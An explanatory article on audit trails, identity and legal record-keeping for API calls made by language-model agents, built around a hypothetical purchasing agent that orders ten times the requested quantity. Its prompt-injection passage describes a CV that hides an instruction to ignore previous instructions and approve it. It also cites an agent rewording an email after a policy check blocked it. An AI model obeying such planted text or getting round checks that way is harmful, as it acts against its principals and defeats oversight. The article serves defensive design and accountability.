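# Audit trails and accountability for actions taken by autonomous software agents

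## What an agent-initiated API call is and why its records differ

Computer systems have long sent requests to one another without a person in between. A shop's website sends a payment company a request to charge a card, and a payroll program sends a bank instructions to pay the staff. Each request goes through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs. An API call is one such request, either to read data or to perform an action. In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which calls the program will make and when.

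An agent, by contrast, is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose and carry out actions with little or no human approval of each one. The programmer specifies which calls are possible, and the model chooses among them and fills in the details as it works, so it may send a call that no person wrote or saw. If that call does damage, the people affected have to reconstruct what happened from whatever the computers involved recorded.

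In a hypothetical case, Ana, an office manager, tells her firm's purchasing agent to reorder 40 filters at €50 each, for a total of €2,000. The firm has capped the agent's authority at €2,500. The agent orders 400 filters for €20,000 through the supplier's API, and the supplier ships them.

Several parties are involved in that order. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and Ana gives instructions as its employee. The firm is also the deployer, the organisation that configures the agent, gives it credentials and uses it. A software company, the developer, built the agent. The language model inside it comes from a model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The supplier is the API operator, which runs the interface that took the order and the system behind it. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a firm writes its own agent or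 a model provider sells a finished one.

### The path of a single call

The language model requests an operation, and another program carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, describes a contract in which the programmer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take, and the model returns a structured request for one of them. The guide states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for that company's models.

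Ana's message first reaches the agent program, the ordinary code around the model. The program sends the model her message with standing instructions and a list of tools, perhaps one that searches a catalogue and one that places orders. The model returns a short block of data containing the name of the ordering tool and its arguments, which are the values to fill in, here the item and a quantity of 400. Nothing has happened yet outside the program and the model. The program then reads those values, attaches an access token (a digital credential that shows what the caller may do) and sends the call to the supplier. The supplier's system checks the token, books the order and returns a confirmation. The program passes the confirmation to the model along with the conversation so far, and the model either proposes another call or writes a closing message to Ana.

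| Step | Systems that can write a record of it |
|---|---|
| Ana gives her instruction | Agent program |
| The program sends the instruction and the list of tools to the model | Agent program, model provider |
| The model proposes an order for 400 | Model provider, agent program |
| The program sends the call with its access token | Agent program, and any gateway the deployer has placed on the way out |
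| The supplier's system accepts the order and the supplier ships | Supplier |
| The confirmation comes back and goes to the model | Supplier, agent program, model provider |

Only the agent program handles both Ana's words and the call sent to the supplier. The supplier can prove that an order for 400 arrived under the firm's credential, but it cannot know that Ana asked for 40. The model provider has Ana's request for 40 and the proposed order for 400, but it knows only what the program reported back about the execution. The fullest account therefore comes from the software whose behaviour is in dispute, running on machines that the deployer or the developer controls. This makes the supplier's entry especially valuable, because it is an independent record of the same action, written by a system outside the agent's control.

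A copy of the model's proposal is also a poor substitute for a copy of the call, because the outside system may receive values that the model never produced. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in values that the program already has, so code that knows which order a refund concerns should insert the order number itself. The model's proposal carries an identifier that links it to the call, and the program repeats that identifier when it returns the result.

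Anthropic runs some tools in its own data centres, including those for web search, page retrieval and code execution. A single request can trigger several of them before the deployer receives an answer. The deployer's program gets a list of what ran and what came back. The deployer relies on the provider's account of these steps, while the provider relies on the deployer's account of all other steps.

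### Logs, audit trails and accountability

All of these systems keep logs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as records of events in an organisation's systems and networks. Engineers keep logs mostly to find faults and record what helps with that, but an audit trail must do more. One definition in NIST's glossary calls for a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of a transaction from its inception to its result. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the security rules for payment cards, treats "audit log" and "audit trail" as the same thing, though it asks that the trail be independently verifiable. It is still useful to distinguish the two by purpose. An audit trail is a log kept so that someone else can later establish who did what, when and with what authority.

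A log can record every event and still lack the details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database. The log shows that a call took place but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor cannot tell what the agent requested or received. In the paper's other example, an agent sends an email about a customer. The log shows the customer lookup and the email but omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, the retry with altered wording, and the human approval that followed. Without those steps, nobody can tell a clean run from a successful attempt to get around the rule.

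The same paper distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Auditability means that a system produces and preserves enough evidence to make auditing possible. Accountability is the goal, which Nian and colleagues define as the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. They therefore argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

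That follows almost directly from their definition. In everyday use, though, accountability means having to explain an action and bear its consequences, and a contract or statute can put a firm in that position however bad its records are. A rule that the deployer pays for whatever its agent orders would make Ana's firm accountable even if every log had vanished. But the firm would lose the means to show that the fault lay with someone else, or to find the fault and fix it.

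### What changes when nobody presses the button

If Ana had bought the filters herself on the supplier's website, she would have logged in under her own name, typed a quantity, looked at the total and clicked a button. The supplier's entry for that click would be decent evidence of who acted, what she wanted and what she did. When an agent places the order, the same entry is no longer good evidence of all three.

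Instructions to agents tend to be broader than the actions that follow. Ana's was fairly precise, but an office manager might instead say "keep us stocked with filters" and leave the brand, quantity and timing open. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent security, warns that agents given broad, high-level instructions can try several paths to a goal, in ways that are hard to predict, and use unexpected tools or data. A record of such an instruction shows what the person wanted in general, but not that they consented to the particular call.

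The name in the record may be wrong as well. People commonly let agents use their passwords, or run them on a laptop under their own account, because it is the quickest way to get started. The supplier's log then lists Ana as the buyer whether she or the agent sent the order. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it later. Ana can blame the agent for an order she placed herself, and the firm can blame her for one she never saw. Giving the agent its own identity and credentials avoids much of this, provided the record also links the agent to the person or firm it acts for.

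Text from strangers can also redirect an agent. An agent that shops, for example, has to read catalogue pages, emails and supplier messages. In an attack that security engineers call prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate with no direct access to that system may still get an interview by hiding a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV.

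The article's title compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database engine never executes. Prompt injection is so hard to stop because a language model has no equivalent marking. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and the user's order and the stranger's web page arrive in the same stream. Filters and special training can lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and that where a model's output drives API calls, designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those APIs.

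A record of the call alone will not reveal the attack. An order for 400 looks the same whether the model made a mistake or a catalogue page contained a hidden line about quantities. Telling the two apart requires the text that went into the model, and David C suggests that operators consider logging the model's full input and output alongside its tool use and API calls. Failed calls are also worth examining, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

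An investigator can seldom establish what an agent did by running it again, because the same input can produce different outputs. Models normally choose each word partly at random. Operators can turn this randomness off, but results still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to server traffic. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on traffic, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can lead to a different answer. The article explains how to remove this effect, but only whoever runs the servers can apply the fix, and that is rarely the deployer.

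*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary by running 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times on each of six models. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. Across the 1,140 runs, the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments they passed to those tools were less similar, at 0.69, and only 0.52 for deliberately vague requests. Much of this variation was harmless ("Alice" in one run, "alice" in the next), and it did not predict failure. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more consistent. But an order quantity is also an argument, so it can vary between runs. If Ana's firm repeats her instruction and gets an order for 40, it learns that the agent can order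 40, but it still can't be certain what happened on the day the agent ordered 400.

One request can also produce many calls. A sentence from Ana can lead to a catalogue search, a stock check, a price comparison and an order, and OpenAI tells programmers to assume that any model response may contain several calls. Nian and colleagues trace the chain from user to agent to skill (a packaged add-on, often from a third party) to tool to outside service, and the service's log may show only the last link. Asking a person to approve every step can backfire. NIST expects that if the requests come too often, people will get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving, and the recorded approvals will no longer be evidence that anyone thought about them.

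Standards bodies are at an early stage with this. The central problem is how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent verifiably, and how to bind those actions to human authorisation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put it to the public as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's abbreviation for super intelligence), summarises the replies and still invites comments. The practice guide that the concept paper names as the final product is not out yet.

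### Three questions about the filters

Ana asked for 40 filters, but the agent ordered 400, and her firm now has a bill for €20,000. We don't know where the extra zero came from. The model may have produced it unprompted, or text on a catalogue page may have led the model to it. Or the model may have correctly proposed 40, and the program then treated that as 40 packs of ten and ordered 400 single filters. Each explanation would leave evidence in a different place: the model's output, the model's input, or a mismatch between the model's proposal and the API call.

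The order went beyond Ana's instruction and the €2,500 cap, so inside the firm it looks unauthorised. Proving that requires showing what the cap was at the time and what the order was worth. A log that kept the quantity but not the price could not settle the point. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable because the record lacks a field that the rule depends on, and other logging cannot make up for it. The supplier's position is different because it received a valid credential and may never have heard of the cap.

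Several parties could be responsible for the order. The firm chose the agent and gave it the means to buy. The developer wrote the code that let through an order for eight times the limit, the model provider supplied the model that may have written the wrong number, and the supplier shipped the goods. Liability, the legal responsibility to compensate for harm or face a penalty for it, depends on contracts and law as well as facts, so even a perfect record of the order would not fully settle who is liable.

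## What the law requires of records, for people and for AI systems

Most record-keeping law is specific to an industry. Ana's firm has to keep the supplier's invoice for the tax authorities, but an ordinary business can largely decide what its purchasing agent logs. Drug makers, card processors, hospitals and stockbrokers have much less freedom. Auditors in those industries already demand specific records when a person enters a transaction, and some of the rules also take machines into account.

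Four sets of rules cover much of that practice. Companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follow Part 11 of its regulations, which sets the conditions for accepting electronic records in place of paper. Part 11 appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, as *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). Businesses that handle payment cards are bound by contract rather than statute to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must meet the security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The rule's logging provisions are in the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*. Stockbrokers must follow Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers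 and dealers*.

### One person, one account

PCI DSS requires every user to have a unique ID before accessing card data or the systems around it, so that each action can be traced to an individual. It permits shared logins only in exceptional circumstances, because anyone who knows a shared password could have taken the actions logged under it. Management must approve the shared use and limit its duration, and the firm must confirm who is using the account and attribute every action to one person. HIPAA likewise requires a unique name or number for tracking each user.

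Part 11 is stricter because it deals with signatures. Each electronic signature belongs to one person and may not be reused by or reassigned to anyone else. The organisation must verify that person's identity before issuing the signature. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an ID code and a password, which only their owner may use. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

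An agent cannot meet those conditions itself. Only the owner of a signature's components may use them, so an employee who gives an agent her code and password to sign production records has very probably broken the rule, even if she would have approved every record. Someone defending automated signing might argue that Part 11 defines an electronic signature as one that an individual executes, adopts or "authorises", but the owner-only rule makes that argument hard to sustain.

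Existing rules already allow software to have its own account. The PCI Security Standards Council treats an ID as belonging to either a person or a process, and HIPAA limits access to "persons or software programs" with the necessary rights. But the rules for software accounts suit software with fixed behaviour. PCI DSS exempts accounts that perform automated functions from multi-factor authentication, the extra login check that people must pass to reach card data. It also restricts people from logging in through such accounts, because the log would then show only the program's name.

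Those provisions work well for a script that runs the same report every night. An agent using the same account chooses its actions much as an employee would, but no employee has logged in, so the limits on interactive use don't clearly apply. The standard has no separate category for this case. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* address agentic systems, but they are only guidance.

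### What an entry has to contain

PCI DSS is the most specific of the four about what a log must contain. For each event, it requires the user's identification, the type of event, the date and time, whether the attempt succeeded, where it originated, and the name of the data, component or service affected. The events include individual access to card data, everything an administrator does, failed access attempts, changes to credentials, and any stopping or pausing of the log. Organizations must review the most important logs every day, usually with the help of automated tools.

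If the filter supplier's ordering system followed that pattern, the log entry for Ana's order would show the firm's account, that an order was created, the time, that it succeeded, the address the call came from and the name of the ordering system. It would not need to show the quantity ordered, 400, or the 40 that Ana asked for. The standard is mainly meant for detecting intruders and tracing what they touched, and the order record would normally hold the quantity anyway. The Council also advises firms to log only essential information, because logs are themselves sensitive. A firm could therefore pass a PCI DSS assessment with logs that would not explain its own agent's mistake.

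Part 11 comes closer to preserving the values. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record when an operator's entries and actions create, change or delete a record, and changes must not obscure previously recorded information. If an agent overwrote a saved quantity of 40 with 400, the system would have to preserve the 40. But if 400 was the first figure saved, the trail would show nothing unusual, because the error would have occurred inside the agent program or the model before there was a record for Part 11 to protect.

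The HIPAA provision calls for mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient data, but it doesn't list the fields to record and leaves the details to the organisation. The US health department is working on amendments to the security rule and has moved the projected date of the final version from May 2026 to July 2027. In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that only some of the proposals will survive, probably the less controversial ones. In the meantime, a hospital that deploys an agent has to decide for itself what counts as a sufficient record.

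### When the actor is an automated process

For years the SEC required brokers to keep electronic records on storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Many firms ran a second system just to comply. SEC examiners seldom asked for records from it, because the firm's everyday system was easier to search, and turned to the unalterable copy mainly when they suspected tampering. Under amendments the SEC explained in the Federal Register (2022), a broker may instead use its ordinary business system if that system keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion and can re-create the original record.

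The proposed version of that alternative would have required firms to record the date and time of "operator entries and actions", a phrase also used in Part 11, and the individuals responsible. National Regulatory Services, a compliance consultancy, objected that the actor is often an automated system, and the SEC agreed. The final rule drops "operator entries", covers both human and automated actions, and requires the individual's identity only "if applicable".

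This solved the immediate problem of having no name to enter when software changed a record. As a result, the rule expressly requires the time of such a change but not the identity of the program that made it. A general clause requires any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable, and a careful firm would read it as covering the program's identity. Still, a broker running several agents could meet the specific requirements with a trail that doesn't show which of them acted.

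The audit-trail provision also covers only finished records. The SEC removed a reference to "interim iterations" to make clear that it does not cover drafts unless another rule requires brokers to keep them. In Nian and colleagues' email example, the provision would not by itself require the broker to keep the blocked draft. Other parts of Rule 17a-4 are more useful here. They require brokers to keep business communications and any approvals of them, as well as powers of attorney and other evidence that a customer has granted discretionary authority over an account. That last category closely matches the mandate under which an agent trades.

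The rulemaking also included a dispute that recurs with AI. Industry groups wanted a flexible standard of "appropriate systems and controls", and one of them, the Financial Services Institute, complained that the audit-trail option dictated technology and would hold back innovation. The SEC answered that its version set an outcome examiners can test, which is whether the system can produce an altered or deleted record in its original form. Examiners can't test "appropriate" as directly. I think the SEC is right about storage, but for agents it is harder to decide which records must exist in the first place, and the amendments did not address that.

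### A precedent for machine decisions

Under the EU securities directive MiFID II and its companion regulation, MiFIR, both in effect since January 2018, investment firms report their transactions to national regulators. MiFIR requires each report to identify the people or computer algorithms within the firm responsible for the investment decision and its execution.

The report has a separate field for each of those roles, and the detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/590. If a fund manager's algorithm decides to buy shares under a client's discretionary mandate and a human trader then chooses the exchange, the investment-decision field contains the algorithm's code and the execution field contains the trader's national identifier. If a person and an algorithm are both involved in the execution, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.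 Exchanges and other trading venues keep order records with the same designations, so a regulator can trace the decision-maker from the order to the trade.

A firm must fill in the field with a code that is unique to each set of program code or trading strategy, because the word "algorithm" alone is not enough. It must use the code consistently and never reassign it to a different algorithm. The code adds information about how the decision was made, and the report still identifies the regulated firm responsible for it.

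This European rule is the closest existing template for agent records, but it does not easily fit language-model agents. A trading algorithm usually belongs to the firm, which knows when the code changes. An agent's behaviour depends on its program, its standing instructions, its tools and a model that another company may update. An identifier for the program alone could stay the same when the model changed. To serve the rule's purpose, the identifier would also have to specify the model version and the instructions.

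Delegated Regulation 2017/574, the standard that accompanied MiFID II in 2018, also limited how far a trading firm's clock could drift from Coordinated Universal Time. The limit was one second for voice trading, one millisecond for most other activity and 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading. PCI DSS requires firms to synchronise their clocks with recognised sources but sets no numerical limit. If an agent sends several calls within a second, clocks that disagree by a second could put the calls in the wrong order, so the European approach of setting tighter limits for faster activity is the more useful one to copy.

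### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties specifically for AI systems, but only for those it classes as high-risk. An agent can fall into that class in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including hiring, access to education, credit scoring of individuals, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second is through Annex I, which lists product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product, as with many medical devices.

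The classification therefore depends on what the agent is used for, not on how autonomous it is. Ana's purchasing agent is not high-risk just because it can spend €20,000 without approval. The recruiter's system in David C's example, which scores job applications, falls under Annex III even if it never sends an outside call. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. If Ana's firm used its office agent to rank job applicants, the agent's classification would change. The firm might also take on the duties of the system's "provider", the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. That company is usually the agent's developer and need not be the model provider.

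Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. These product-safety purposes only partly overlap with the needs of a supplier disputing a bill. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

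Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. No comparable list exists for an agent that screens tenants or applicants.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

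The phrase about control matters for agents because several companies may each hold part of the record of a single call. A deployer that runs its own agent program controls that program's log, but if the developer hosts the program, the developer may control the log instead. The company that supplies only the language model may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, and then neither article would cover its log of inputs and outputs. A deployer that expects to need that log would have to secure it by contract.

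None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026), postponed both dates. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Even then, six months will be short by the standards of the older rules.

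| Rule | What the organisation keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, where under its control | 6 months |
| PCI DSS | Audit logs | 12 months, with the latest 3 immediately available |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications and their approvals, evidence of discretionary authority | 3 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Daily records of trades, and some other core records | 6 years |
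| MiFIR | Data on orders and transactions | 5 years |
| HIPAA | Required policies and documentation (the rule does not name audit logs) | 6 years |
| FDA Part 11 | Audit trail of a required record | As long as the record itself |

The eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003) requires organisations to keep their policies, and records of any action, activity or assessment that HIPAA's security rule requires them to document, for six years. It is arguable whether raw access logs count, so a cautious hospital has reason to keep them for six years too.

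Part 11 has the most sensible principle because it requires an audit trail to be kept at least as long as the record it explains. Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, a deployer could delete the log showing how an agent rejected an application while still holding the application itself. However, a deployer that faces complaints or lawsuits over a longer period would struggle to defend keeping logs for only six months as suited to the system's purpose.

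### Standards in progress and Singapore's framework

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The international standard on AI system logging is ISO/IEC 24970, which Zhao found in September 2026 had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August. The European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of a framework on trustworthy AI. The European standards bodies listed it as "Under Approval" on 29 September.

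For firms under the AI Act, the European document will probably matter more. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. Completing an international standard does not by itself give it that effect. Until the reference is published, a firm can build its logs to either draft, but it risks the final text, or a regulator's reading of Article 12, requiring more.

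Singapore, by contrast, has a voluntary framework specifically for agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to assess risks before deployment and to limit each agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. Organisations should also keep people meaningfully accountable by defining when a person must approve an action. They should apply technical controls and testing throughout the agent's life, and give users enough information and training to use agents responsibly.

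The framework starts from what an agent can do, while the AI Act starts from how sensitive its use is. The framework therefore addresses systems like Ana's purchasing agent, which the Act's logging duties do not cover. If the firm had followed the framework, it would have set a spending limit and an approval point before the agent placed any orders, and could then check the €20,000 order against both. However, the framework is voluntary, so the firm cannot be fined for ignoring it.

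Traceable agents have support well beyond Singapore's government. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report's ten principles include traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. It draws on practices at leading developers and finds that they vary considerably in maturity, with research still under way in areas such as multi-agent systems.

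### Carrying the human rules over to agents

Much of the existing practice still applies to agents. Clocks may need to be more accurate for software than for employees, but the requirement itself is the same. A five-year retention rule for orders is just as reasonable when an agent places them. Difficulties start where the old rules relied on a person to supply something the log had no field for.

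Intent is the clearest case. None of the four American rules has a field for what the user wanted. The closest is the stated meaning of a Part 11 signature. When no person makes an entry from which intent can be inferred, the record has to include the instruction and its limits. In this example, those are Ana's request for 40 filters and the €2,500 cap. The model's explanation of its choice may help an investigator, but it is evidence about the model's output and cannot replace a record of what Ana wanted.

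A person can still approve an agent's actions, provided they do so beforehand and the record shows what they approved. Zhao favours letting a person approve a defined batch of actions at once, because having to click for every call can make people stop paying attention, and approval of a defined batch is still specific enough to check.

Separation of duties means that no one person controls every step of a transaction. Companies commonly have one employee approve a payment and another make it, and, as Zhao notes, they record the approval independently. Part 11 similarly requires signature controls to ensure that using someone else's signature takes the collaboration of at least two people. An agent that holds both the buyer's and the approver's credentials defeats the separation of duties, though the log would still show two names.

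Splitting the work between a buying agent and an approving agent is only a partial remedy. If both run on the same model and read the same catalogue page, a hidden instruction on that page may mislead both. An administrator who controls both agents can also change either one. The approving step needs a different person, or at least a system that the buying agent cannot influence, and that system should write its own record of the decision.

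| Requirement | Existing practice for people | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | One account per person; PCI DSS and HIPAA also recognise software, and MiFIR names algorithms | Needs adapting: the record must identify the agent and its version, and the person or firm it acts for |
| Intent | Auditors infer it from a person's entry, click or signature | Assumes a human: the deployer must keep the instruction and limits as separate evidence |
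| Approval | A named person signs, with a stated meaning and time | Assumes a human where the law requires a signature; elsewhere needs adapting, so that approval comes first and covers the specific action or batch |
| Time | Synchronised clocks and time-stamped entries | Carries over unchanged, though fast sequences of calls need finer clocks |
| Retention | From 12 months to 6 years, or the life of the record | Carries over unchanged for existing records; the AI Act adds a six-month minimum for high-risk systems' logs |
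| Separation of duties | Different people request, approve and carry out a transaction | Needs adapting: separate accounts are not enough if one agent or administrator controls them all |

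## Naming the agent and the person who authorised the call

A supplier can record only the names in the credential attached to the call. For the supplier's log to show that the purchasing agent at Ana's firm placed the filter order on her behalf, the agent's credential must name both the agent and Ana. Most firms do not yet issue such credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

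### What the agent's name refers to

Otsuka and colleagues separate several things that people lump together as an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent (its standing instructions and the tools it may use), the running process, and the authority a person has delegated to the agent. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. A certificate for one of those processes proves that a trusted program is at the other end of the connection, but does not show what the program will do next.

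For the filter order, the most useful name is that of the configured agent, because the firm set it up and can correct it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on rules for such names. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent have exactly one identifier, such as spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent, which stays stable for as long as that identity exists. The agent must also hold a cryptographic key that lets others check the name, because any program can put an identifier in a message.

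An IETF working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and continues it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for all the functions needed to identify agents and control their access. The draft is unfinished and mostly combines existing standards. As with the codes for trading algorithms, the firm has to record the model version and the instructions separately.

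Giving every agent its own credential is difficult in practice. A draft filed with the IETF in August 2026 under the short title WAG describes customers who create agents for each chat channel, code repository or pipeline. The person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the systems it will use, so all the agents in an installation share one credential, and the API operator can't tell which agent took an action.

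### Three credentials and the log entries they produce

An API key is a secret string that the supplier gives a customer, and any program that sends it gets access. If Ana's firm puts the same key in five agents and a nightly script, the supplier's log shows only that the firm's key created an order for 400 filters. NIST points out that such keys do not prove identity and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key may be enough for a supplier that only wants to know whom to invoice. The problem is mainly the firm's, because it can't tell which of its programs placed the order, or whether a thief did.

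The firm could instead let the agent present Ana's own access token, which security engineers call impersonation. The supplier's log then names only Ana, as it does when an agent uses her password. This is more misleading than a shared key, which leaves the person's name blank, because the log attributes the agent's call to Ana. The system that issued the token may have a record that an agent was using it, but it isn't required to keep one.

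With delegation, the token identifies Ana as the person represented and the purchasing agent as the party acting. The supplier can log both.

| Credential | What the supplier's log can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | The firm's key created an order for 400 | Which agent or person was involved |
| Ana's token, used by the agent | Ana created an order for 400 | That an agent was involved at all |
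| Token naming Ana and the agent | The purchasing agent, acting for Ana, created an order for 400 | That Ana asked for 40, or that the cap was €2,500 |

### Exchanging tokens, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. An authorization server decides what access to allow and issues tokens for it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another, including one that names two parties.

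Suppose the supplier runs an authorization server for its ordering API, and that server accepts identity tokens from Ana's firm. The exchange would go like this:

1. Ana signs in, and the agent program obtains a token that identifies her, called the subject token. It can include a "may_act" field stating that the purchasing agent is allowed to act for her.
2. The program obtains a second token, the actor token, which identifies the agent.
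3. The program sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one that will work at the ordering API, with permission to create orders.
4. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy, which may include checking "may_act".
5. The server issues the new token, and the program attaches it to the order.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.supplier.example",
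  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "nbf": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "sub": "ana@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent"
  }
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the API it is meant for. The two long numbers are times, in seconds since 1970, and make the token valid for five minutes. "Scope" lists what the token permits. "Sub", short for subject, identifies Ana, and "act", short for actor, identifies the agent. The server signs the whole token, so the agent can't edit it.

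A firm can follow this procedure and still end up with impersonation. If the program sends Ana's token without an actor token, the resulting token names only Ana. Even if the program sends both, the result may not include both names, because Jones and colleagues leave that choice to the server. And if the supplier's logging code copies "sub" and ignores "act", the log entry will read as though Ana placed the order herself. The firm should decode a token from its live system and ask the supplier for a sample log entry before relying on either.

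A token can also name both the user and the agent without token exchange. Under the AIMS draft, when a user approves an agent through an ordinary OAuth screen, the resulting token identifies the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id". That is enough when one agent calls one API. However, the agent's name can appear in different places in different tokens. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent the acting party across token types, and drafts one.

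### What the token leaves out

The token above lets its holder create orders and contains no quantity, price or spending limit. It would be as valid for 400 filters as for 40, so nothing in it would cause the supplier's system to refuse the €20,000 order. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the security question is whether the right person authorised the specific action, which holding a credential doesn't show. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which every consequential action is reliably traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

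The firm can ask for a narrower token. NIST's blog post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for permissions more detailed than a word like "orders.create". With it, the firm could request permission for a single purchase of up to €2,500. That helps only if the supplier's software reads the limit and compares it with the order. The software then rejects the order for 400 before anything ships, and can log the limit beside the amount. A per-order limit would still let through ten orders of €2,400 each, so someone also has to keep a running total.

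Transaction tokens, another IETF proposal, carry details such as the amount. They are mainly meant for passing a request between parts of a company's system after it arrives. The AIMS draft explains that a thief who finds an ordinary access token in a log file could use it to start a new transaction or raise the amount, whereas a transaction token works only for the transaction it describes. In Ana's case, though, the amount would already be wrong when the request arrived, so the token would protect the incorrect €20,000 from alteration, not the intended €2,000.

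### When one agent hands the job to another

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses the supplier and then passes the job to a separate ordering agent. RFC 8693 can record that hand-over by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
"sub": "ana@firm.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/ordering-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent"
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. An auditor reading from the inside out sees that the purchasing agent handed over to the ordering agent, which made the call for Ana.

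The standard requires API operators to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when they decide whether to allow a call. Earlier actors in this history are "informational only". The supplier could see from the log that a suspicious agent had handled the job, but it may not refuse the call for that reason. Nesting doesn't reduce permissions either. The authorization server may issue a narrower token at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to.

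The missing rule is called scope attenuation. Otsuka and colleagues define it as a requirement that each hand-over narrow, and never widen, the set of permitted actions. If the firm allows the set P₀ and the agents down the chain receive P₁, P₂ and so on, then each set must lie within the one before it:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ

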